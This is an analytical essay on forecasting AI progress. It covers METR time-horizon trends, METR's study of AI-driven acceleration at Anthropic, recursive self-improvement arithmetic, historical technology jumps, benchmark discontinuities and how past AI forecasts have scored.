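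Neither result refutes the general idea that progress consists of successive S-curves. Its proponents can add a third curve for whatever Anthropic did in early 2026, move the last turning point to 2027 and fit the data again. But if they add a curve every time progress continues, their model can't predict a plateau. To predict one, they would have to name the technologies in advance and say how far each can go, which is roughly what Alexander asks of people who expect the trend to end soon.

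METR's original trend, which doubles every seven months, was also too low, predicting a little under four hours for April 2026. Mythos Preview was far above both forecasts, so the rate of progress on METR's tasks seems to have changed, but in the opposite direction from the one Ge and colleagues worried about.

### The infinite time horizon

One argument for acceleration does not depend on data. METR ascribes an infinite time horizon to AGI, because a system that can do whatever people can do, however long it takes them, would succeed more than half the time at tasks of any length. A horizon that grows exponentially is always finite. If it starts at one hour and doubles every seven months, it reaches about 145,000 hours in ten years. So if AGI in this sense ever arrives, horizons must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

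That happens if each doubling takes less time than the one before:

time until the horizon is infinite = length of first doubling ÷ (1 − r)

Here r is the length of each doubling as a fraction of the previous one. If the first takes 129 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 1,290 days, or about three and a half years. If each takes 5% less, they fit into about seven years.

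The argument is valid, but it isn't evidence that AI research will speed up, because the infinity comes from the unit of measurement. Suppose a model makes a fatal mistake in 4% of the hours it works, and developers lower this failure rate by one percentage point a year. The horizon is 0.69 divided by the failure rate, so it starts at 17 hours, rises to 23, 35 and then 69 hours, and becomes infinite in the fourth year, even though the developers made the same improvement every year.

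AGI defined by economic value doesn't require an infinite horizon either. A career is about 80,000 working hours, and few tasks take more than a year. Starting from Mythos Preview's 17.4 hours and doubling every 129 days, METR's trend reaches 2,000 hours, or one working year, in September 2028 and 80,000 hours in summer 2030. Because an ordinary exponential reaches any finite target, anyone who expects acceleration needs evidence about what drives progress.

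### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR looked for that evidence inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which included scores for unreleased models, measures of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, training compute and spending on AI agents. METR also conducted about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

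METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of the company's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). After weighing the other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

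A change of this size greatly affects forecasts. Epoch's index had been rising by 14 points a year. On METR's tasks, a rise of about five points corresponds to a doubling of the 80% time horizon, so that pace implies one doubling every 130 days. If Anthropic's index behaves similarly, 1.9 times that pace means a doubling every 69 days, with an interval of 47 to 87 days.

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the scores differently, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off gain. Allowing for this, Ord estimates a pace only about 1.4 times the old one. Scores from later models can test this, because after a one-off gain they should go back to rising at the old rate. METR had three newer, unreleased models to consider, but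 they finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and four months is too short to measure the rate well.

There are still reasons to take the estimate seriously. METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other benchmarks and some models left out, and nearly every version gave a pace about twice the old one. Rodriguez also mentions that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, hoping to cast doubt on it, and was convinced. But Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. Anthropic may have been catching up, in which case its old rate was unusually low and 1.9 is too high for the whole field.

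### How much of it is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research. It calls this number very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If that estimate is right, then without AI's help Anthropic would now be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

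One piece of evidence is that the scores began to climb faster around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code for hours by itself. Another is that Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research tasks from start to finish early in 2026, but about a quarter of them by August, under human supervision. Staff also said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company.

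Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything not already public, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes would give competitors "a roadmap for others to go faster", and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris answers Ord by pointing out that METR relied mainly on the redacted material rather than on the scores. He may well be right, but readers would have to trust evidence they can't see. METR adds that much of this evidence can be interpreted in several ways and that its own staff still disagree.

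The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer another explanation, which is that the inputs to research have been growing. METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely without remarkable growth in some input, because each gain is harder to find than the last. In a note from July, METR (2026) had also explained that working out AI's share of progress requires estimating what human researchers and training compute contributed.

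But growing inputs explain an acceleration only if they have started to grow faster. If every tenfold increase in inputs produces the same gain, inputs that grow fivefold a year produce steady progress, and they would have to grow 25-fold a year to double the pace. METR rules this out for training compute. Staff, data and the compute that researchers use for experiments are still possible causes. METR thinks a hiring spree or new data could have started the acceleration but could not have kept it going this long. The public version of the report contains too little information for anyone else to test that.

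Data from OpenAI show how hard the two explanations are to separate. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, when OpenAI's researchers were using coding agents more and also had more compute. Among researchers who used agents, the median daily usage cost more than $600 at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 by October. An economist could count this money as a growing input, since it pays for chips, while METR could count it as AI doing research.

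The forecast depends on whether the acceleration comes from spending or from better models. If it comes from spending, it should fade when companies can no longer multiply their budgets. If it comes from better models, it could continue on a constant budget, because each model would be better at research than the last. A company could test this by fixing a few teams' budgets for agents for a year while giving those teams each new model as it appeared.

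### From twice the pace to ten times

Forecasters responded to METR's report within weeks. According to thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for an AI that can take over AI research to 2027. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the organisation that METR grew out of, gave three lectures and an interview to Patel. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. By superintelligence he means AI much better than people at almost everything, a higher bar than AGI. According to thezvi, Christiano changed his mind because of how well AI now does research in mathematics and computer science, and because of what METR and Anthropic had reported about the rate of progress.

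A year of progress at twice the old pace would not obviously produce superintelligence. At 1.9 times Epoch's figure of 14 points a year, models would gain 27 points in a year, slightly more than the 24 gained in the large advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Christiano expects the acceleration to continue and thinks ten years of progress could happen in one. The pace doubled once over the past year. If it started at twice the old pace and doubled every six months, the next year would bring three years' worth of progress at the old rate. Doubling every three months would bring 7.5 years' worth.

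Rodriguez describes the extreme case, in which each successive two years of progress takes half as long as the last: one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. If the halving continued without limit, these periods would add up to two years. The same arithmetic gives a definite date on which a time horizon becomes infinite.

Whether anything like this happens depends on how much further progress each improvement produces. If a ten-point gain improves AI's research enough to produce more than ten points in the next round, progress sustains itself. If it produces fewer, each round is smaller than the last and the effect dies out. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If it needs to be 5 times stronger, ten points of progress made by people lead to two more, then 0.4, and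 so on, for a total of 12.5.

METR's numbers suggest a stronger loop. If AI causes 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it accounts for 38% of Anthropic's present progress, and in this simple model the strength of the loop equals AI's share. That is about twice the top of Naam's range but well below the level required for a runaway process. But the loop can strengthen as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months, though it says its view on this changed several times during the study.

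Christiano's forecast therefore requires the loop to become much stronger very soon. One in three is a defensible estimate if you think AI is about to take over the research that people still do, but much too high if you think that research is the hardest part. Mowshowitz thinks forecasters should have expected METR's result, but he also warned them not to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

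### Refining methods and finding new ones

If AI can only refine existing methods, faster research also means reaching the limits of those methods sooner. At twice the pace, improvements that would have lasted four years run out in two, and people still have to find the next paradigm. Automated research would then produce rapid progress followed by the plateau that Ge and colleagues describe. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball similarly distinguishes automation that speeds up the present kind of AI from automation that changes what AI is.

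AI agents are clearly good at refinement. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, gave an agent 11,000 hours on high-end chips to find the best mixture of training data for a small model that works with images and text. The agent's mixture raised the model's average score from 58.8% to 62.8%. Hugging Face's own researchers had spent more than 200,000 chip hours on the mixture it beat. The two totals are not directly comparable because the agent could build on the researchers' work, but it also challenged some of their conclusions and found flaws in the benchmarks.

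Prime Intellect, an AI company, entered AI agents in a contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. Over about 10,000 runs, the agents were very good at adjusting settings and combining known methods. But they struggled to come up with new methods and needed new records set by human competitors to keep improving.

Anthropic made a similar distinction in June, saying that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, The Decoder reports. At OpenAI, the use of agents grew in every phase of research between January and August, but Help Net Security notes that the agents still rarely did high-level planning.

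Thinking of an idea may not be the hardest part. Kirgis, Schwartz, Rabanser and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. They found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive, but the agents dropped these after weak tests on poor or artificial data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Still, people also neglected the methods behind AlexNet for years. Someone had to believe in them long enough to try them at scale, and these agents gave up much sooner.

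These agents ran on publicly available models, and the companies have stronger ones internally. The studies also cover only a few tasks. But the agents' failures are hard to reconcile with the view that AI was about to replace human researchers in 2026, because each of the two papers was a single project and a smaller advance than the transformer.

However, AI systems have begun to solve famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and they could hardly have done so by refining existing proofs. So there is no general barrier to AI having ideas that people missed. But a mathematician or a proof checker can tell whether a proof is right, while a new training method may take weeks to test on expensive chips and may work on small models but not on large ones. AI may therefore find new paradigms later than new proofs, mostly because the experiments are slow and expensive.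 If that is the obstacle, more compute for experiments would help as much as smarter models.

### What would count as a discovery

A convincing test would ask a model to invent a training method as good as one people had recently found. The model would have no internet access, and its training data would have to end before that method became public. Its instructions would give a goal, such as reaching a certain score with half the compute, without hinting at where to look. Nobody would pick out its best ideas or fix a run that had gone wrong. Another team would then have to reproduce the gain on a much larger model.

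The testers would also have to show that the gain came from more than good tuning. They could give a second copy of the model the same budget and ask it only to refine the old method. If the new method beat the refined one by a wide margin, and the margin grew with scale, the first copy would have found an improvement that could not be reached by refining the old method. One success could be luck, so the testers would need to choose perhaps ten past advances beforehand and publish every attempt.

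Reasoning models would be a good case to include, because both ideas that o1 combined were public by the end of 2023. A system that knew only what people knew then and worked out by itself how to combine those ideas at large scale would have reproduced the advance. If AI systems could do this repeatedly, a forecaster should assume breakthroughs will arrive faster than they did when only people were looking for them.

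## Do breakthroughs show up as jumps?

Extending a trend is safer if breakthroughs rarely disturb it. Forecasters can ignore the timing of the next new method if they expect it to shift the trend by a few months, but not if they expect a shift of ten years. Evidence about such shifts comes from the history of technology and from AI's record since 2012.

### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress. Many came from people answering questions on Facebook and Quora or responding to a reward offer, and the researchers found others by searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. They looked for data on measures that each development might have changed, such as the pounds of cotton cleaned per person per day for the cotton gin. They ended up with 38 trends and counted every jump of ten years or more. They called a jump robust if it was clearly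 outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that caused robust jumps of more than a hundred years ahead of the previous trend. The first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead in explosive power per unit of weight, and a superconductor discovered in 1987 was 140 years ahead in the temperature at which it worked. Another five events caused robust jumps of ten to a hundred years, and 48 more departed from trends that were too unclear to confirm a jump. Of the 38 trends studied, 32% had at least one large, robust jump, and these jumps made up about 14% of all progress.

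The 32% is an upper limit for ordinary trends, because the researchers were looking for jumps. The result also depends on what they measured. Nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosions cheaper. The first transatlantic telegraph was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend for a short message, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, counting the less certain ones, while all other trends had 0.7. This difference is mildly reassuring for forecasters who use broad measures of AI.

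Some jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' first plane flew at about 30 miles per hour. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years of progress ahead of ocean liners. By 1919, when a plane first crossed without stopping, planes were about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Someone who followed the speed and range of planes could have foreseen this jump, but the record for Atlantic crossings contained only ships.

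Jumps also tended to come with a change in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate had changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

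AI Impacts' ten-year minimum for a jump is too coarse for AI, because an error of four years would ruin most forecasts of AGI. The study found no jump that large in its two AI trends. AlexNet was a few years ahead of the trend, and chess programs improved so smoothly that a 2008 result four years ahead stands out.

The study's base rate is also hard to apply to AI. Large, robust jumps happened about once per thousand years of a trend and made up 1.4% of new data points. Epoch's capability index had 18 record-setting models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. At those rates, the chance of a large jump in that period is 0.3% if we count years and 22% if we count records, and the study gives no reason to prefer either.

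### How the transformer spread over a decade

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing power a developer needs to get the same result. In 2013 Grace studied several decades of such progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. She concluded that improvements tended to be incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve over the years (quoted in Hernandez and Brown, 2020, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*). She thought progress in her examples was probably faster than typical, since people pay more attention to problems on which progress is fast.

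In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found a less even pattern in language models. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that training methods had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing power it needed. Most single changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the transformer design itself, gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the older type of network that transformers replaced. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

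They then trained both types of network at several sizes. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold when they asked for a modest level of accuracy and 29-fold when they asked for a higher one. By extending these curves, they estimated the gains at the computing budgets of 2023:

| Improvement | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
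| Other improvements | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The gains multiply to about 3,400, close to the published total of 3,360, so the shares are shares of the total's logarithm. A 352-fold gain from one idea is a breakthrough, but it built up gradually because nobody in 2017 trained models large enough to benefit that much. Computing budgets then grew about fourfold a year, and the gain from the idea grew with them.

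Gundlach and colleagues show how misleading the resulting trend can be. If developers keep training larger transformers of one fixed design, the models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, even though nobody has discovered anything new. It doesn't rise at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

A smooth trend is therefore weak evidence that many small ideas produced it. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind credit small changes with most of the gains in efficiency, but on these figures most came from one large idea, and growth in computing power spread its effect over years. If so, the trend could slow when computing budgets stop growing, even if researchers have as many ideas as before.

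These estimates are uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a network learns), so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated to vastly larger computing budgets. They also leave a factor of 6.5 in the earlier estimate of 22,000 unexplained, though small ideas might account for some of it. The study doesn't cover the training of reasoning models.

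Researchers can also miss an idea that helps only at scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method might look unimpressive, or even harmful, in small models and still be valuable in large ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case, in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the available computing power. A large, sudden improvement in algorithms would then have little visible effect until developers had built enough data centres to use it.

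### Epoch's test for a change of pace

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used four measures to test whether reasoning models had changed the trend. The first two were the Epoch Capabilities Index and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch built the third from several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath, and the fourth from WeirdML, which tests models on writing code for unusual machine-learning problems.

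The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, y is the score, t is the time in years, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data.

| Curve | Formula | Progress it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One rate for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Line with a possible break | One line, or two with a break between them | At most one change of rate |
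| Line with a logarithm | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rate that rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rate that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | Rate that rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rate that rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | Infinite score at a finite date |

A curve with more constants will usually fit past data better, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. The researchers fitted each curve to the early models, measured its error on later ones, then added one more model to the early group and repeated. They had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. They also prepared the data in four ways, such as using only record-setting models or only the main releases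 from three companies, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

Progress had clearly sped up on the first three measures, and fitting separate trends for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact shape of the trend is uncertain. Epoch also notes that developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at about the same time, so "reasoning" covers several changes.

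WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted its scores best. Epoch suggests this is because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not focused on in recent training. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change. The three measures that sped up mainly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and other abilities may not have sped up as much.

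In a later version of the chart, which Epoch AI drew from September 2026 data, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first of them. The line for other models was at 132.6 and rising by 6.4 points a year, so the jump was 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at that rate. By June 2026 the reasoning line was 18 points above where the older line would have been if it had continued. About a quarter of that gap came from the initial jump, and the rest came from the reasoning line's faster rise.

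The first reasoning models did not stand out on this index, even on a chart drawn with hindsight. The early version of o1 scored 135.8 and the smaller o1-mini scored 136.6, both within the 90% range that Epoch calculates for the next model on the older line. The breakthrough became obvious three months later, in December, when the full o1 scored 142.7, which was above the range and 16 months ahead of the line.

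### Narrow tests and broad indexes

The same breakthrough produced much larger jumps on some individual benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-1, the first set of Chollet's visual puzzles, language models went from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI announced that its next reasoning model, o3, had scored 76%, or 88% with far more computing power. At the earlier rate of 1.25 points a year, reaching 76% would have taken another 57 years. o3 also raised the record on FrontierMath, which went from 2% to 25% within months.

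Part of the FrontierMath leap depended on how OpenAI ran the test. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 solved only about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it, possibly because it had less computing power or was given a different selection of problems. Scores still kept rising. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro had passed 90% on ARC-AGI-1, which left little room for another leap, and GPT-5.2 had solved about 40% of the main FrontierMath problems. AI systems have since proved theorems that no mathematician had proved, an advance that a test with known answers cannot measure.

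The released o3 scored 147.1 on Epoch's index, which was 20 months ahead of the older trend line but only five weeks ahead of the line for reasoning models. The index combines dozens of benchmarks, so a leap on two of them has a limited effect. This protects forecasters from overreacting when a developer trains for one test, but it also makes a breakthrough in one kind of thinking look small.

### Scores that pass or fail

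A test that scores only the final answer can also make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a task has ten steps and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete the task 0.1% of the time. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, at 90% it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time.

Researchers have disputed whether language models gain "emergent abilities" suddenly as they get larger. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google listed tasks, including some arithmetic, on which small models scored close to zero or no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. A year later Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, models improved smoothly with size.

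Later research suggests that both sides were partly right. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models stayed at chance level until they became good enough at predicting text, even when the scores gave partial credit. Schaeffer and others also found that partial credit does not make every score predictable. On a multiple-choice test, for example, the result depends on the probability the model assigns to each wrong answer as well as to the right one.

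ARC-AGI-1 scores may have hidden progress in the same way. If they follow the S-shaped curve Epoch uses for its index, going from 0.1% to 5% takes about as much improvement as going from 5% to 76%. Models could then have improved as much from 2020 to 2024, when scores barely rose, as they did during the leap. But a score of 0% doesn't show how far below the threshold a model is, so nobody could have used it to predict when the leap would come. The leap also mattered in practice, since people usually need a whole task done correctly.

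### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and described a "striking leap in scores" between the two. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the previous trend. That trend had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of it.

The same scores can make the change look much bigger. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's estimates that progress sped up 1.86-fold if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold if it began with Opus 4.6. The higher estimate implies that two months would bring as much progress as 8.6 months at the earlier rate, but it depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, which the essay concludes was probably an outlier.

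Results differed on other measures. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cites outside estimates that put the model on trend on Epoch's public index. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found the model about seven months ahead of trend. *How good is Mythos?*, however, found it at most a few weeks ahead in cybersecurity and about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering.

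| Measure | Lead over the trend |
|---|---|
| Epoch's public index (outside estimates) | About zero |
| Cybersecurity tests, according to *How good is Mythos?* | Zero to a few weeks |
| SWE-bench Pro | About 3 months |
| Anthropic's version of the index | About 5 months |
| Epoch's cybersecurity index | About 7 months |

Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, Anthropic catching up with its competitors, or an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi also saw no break in the trend after allowing for the model's size and the time that had passed, but considered the renewed ability to build larger models itself a break. Anthropic credited the advance to its human researchers and kept the details secret.

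Todd also proposed a test, calculating from the usual relationship between Anthropic's index and METR's time horizons that Mythos Preview should have an 80% horizon of about six hours. METR later estimated 3.1 hours for an early version. That counts against a large jump, although METR's tasks were too short to measure such a strong model well.

The next releases made a lasting jump look less likely at first. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos announcement, was only 1.0 point above Anthropic's old trend, or less than a month ahead. But it was a weaker model than Mythos Preview, so we can't tell from its score whether the best models were still ahead of the trend. On Epoch's public index, Claude Fable 5 was within two weeks of the existing trend in June. By mid-August, no model on the list had beaten its score, and the record was about seven weeks behind the trend, well within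 the normal scatter.

In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was above the company's historical trend and roughly on the trend it had seen since Mythos Preview, with no sign of further acceleration. Mythos Preview therefore no longer looked like an isolated outlier, but it was still unclear whether it marked a one-off gain or a lasting increase in the rate of progress. A one-off gain would have left the lead over the old trend at 5.8 points. If progress had stayed 1.86 times as fast, the lower of Anthropic's two estimates, the lead would have grown by about five more points by September. The 95% interval for Mythos 5.1's score, 158 to 169, is too wide to distinguish between these possibilities.

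### Which measures reveal a breakthrough

Broad indexes can obscure a breakthrough for a while because models' scores normally vary widely around the trend. On Epoch's index, a model could score about five points above the older trend line and still be within the normal range. If reasoning models had only made progress faster, with no initial jump, their trend line would have taken seven or eight months to leave that range. Measures of algorithmic efficiency can obscure a breakthrough for years, because the gain from one large idea may look like a steady series of small gains. Experiments on small models may not show the breakthrough at all.

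Hard tests that nearly every model fails can reveal a breakthrough sooner, but they also produce false alarms. A leap on one of them may come from all-or-nothing scoring or from training aimed at that test. The o3 results were more convincing because o3 far outscored earlier models on two very different tests, one of visual puzzles and one of advanced mathematics. A test can also miss a change that is clear elsewhere, as WeirdML did.

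A change in the rate of progress affects a forecast more than a jump does. Suppose someone in September 2024 wanted to know when AI would reach a level 40 points above where Epoch's older line stood at the time. Extending that line would have given a wait of six and a quarter years. Including the jump but keeping the old rate would have shortened the wait to five and a half years, and using the new rate as well would have shortened it to two and a half.

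## How past forecasts have scored

Enough AI forecasts have reached their target dates to compare two ways of making them. Some forecasters extrapolate a measured trend, as METR does with time horizons. Others use judgement to estimate a date or probability, which may take a trend into account without strictly following it. Both groups have made large errors, and since 2021 the most common error has been underestimating progress.

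### Before deep learning

In 1957 Herbert Simon, who had built some of the first AI programs with Allen Newell, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. He and Newell had no measured trend to extrapolate. In 1996 a program settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. Both took about four times as long as Simon and Newell had expected.

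The roboticist Hans Moravec projected the falling cost of computing forward. In *Mind Children* (1988) he estimated that a brain does the equivalent of ten trillion calculations a second, and that a $1,000 computer would match it by 2030. A $700 graphics card passed that mark in 2017, 13 years early. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the requirement to be 2,000 times higher, but he still expected a $1,000 machine to meet it around 2019 because he thought the trend would speed up. The cards of 2019 were hundreds of times too slow. Neither projection could show when a machine would think, and hardware that met Moravec's estimate did not bring human-level AI when it arrived.

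Starting in 2012, the economist Robin Hanson asked about a dozen experienced AI researchers how far their subfield had moved toward human ability in the past twenty years. Most said 5% to 10%, and hardly any had noticed progress speeding up. At that rate, going the full distance to human ability would take 200 to 400 years. Hanson was extrapolating from researchers' impressions, most of which he collected before neural networks had taken over the field. Within about a decade, AI systems were writing fluent essays and working code.

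### Contests with fixed dates

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The median forecast was 12.7% for June 2022 and 52% for June 2025. Google's Minerva reached 50.3% at the end of June 2022, about three years ahead of the forecast. MATH was only five months old when the contest began, so the forecasters had almost no trend to extend. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, where they expected 57.1% by June 2022 and the best model scored 67.5%. They slightly overestimated progress on a test of how well image recognition withstands deliberate tampering with the images.

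A larger tournament in 2022, with 169 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments), allows a direct comparison with trend extension. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have come due. Four of these were AI questions, about MATH, MMLU, a reading test called QuALITY and the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. These errors are not independent, because one unexpectedly good generation of language models raises all the scores together.

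Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat two rules that require no knowledge of the subject: assume that nothing changes, or extend the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's, but it did not beat trend extension either. These results are good evidence for starting from a trend, but weaker evidence about AI in particular, since the questions also covered nuclear weapons and clean energy, and the simple rules did well partly because many of the quantities changed slowly.

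People who followed AI closely did better over one year. The newsletter AI Digest surveyed 421 of its readers and followers, mostly junior AI professionals, about the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
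| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced o3, so the question was much easier for anyone who answered after that. Still, the respondents' benchmark forecasts were roughly right, but their revenue forecasts were off by half, although most of them expected faster AI progress than the general public does.

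### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed a standing panel since June 2025. The panel includes 339 experts from industry, universities and policy (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025), and the institute surveys superforecasters and members of the public alongside them. Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, scored his own answers and everyone else's in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026).

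He had predicted a top score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. The best model scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Readers of AI Digest had made a more accurate forecast for 2025, months before the panel made its forecast for 2026. One possible reason the panel did worse is that the version of o3 OpenAI released scored only about 10%, which made the first announcement look like a false alarm.

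Programming scores also rose faster than forecast. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030. Todd reports that the best score at the end of 2025 was 53%.

The typical expert on the panel was assuming that METR's time horizon would double every seven months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest measured 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, exactly what that rate would give. METR's more recent rate, a doubling every 129 days, would give 5.9 hours, and Todd predicted six. On 8 May, before the survey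 had closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced that model two weeks before the survey opened, so the experts lacked only a measurement of a model that already existed.

AI Impacts surveys researchers about much longer periods. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to match the best contestants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, around 2050. In 2025 the model DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's exam, on which the best student had scored 90. But the same researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, and no robot could do so by then.

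### Why the guesses ran low

General caution can't explain these errors, because forecasters in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress in carbon capture. They expected machines to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, depending on the group, but the real figure was 0.01 million. An earlier analysis by the funder Open Philanthropy found a similar split within AI, where forecasters competing for prize money had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers.

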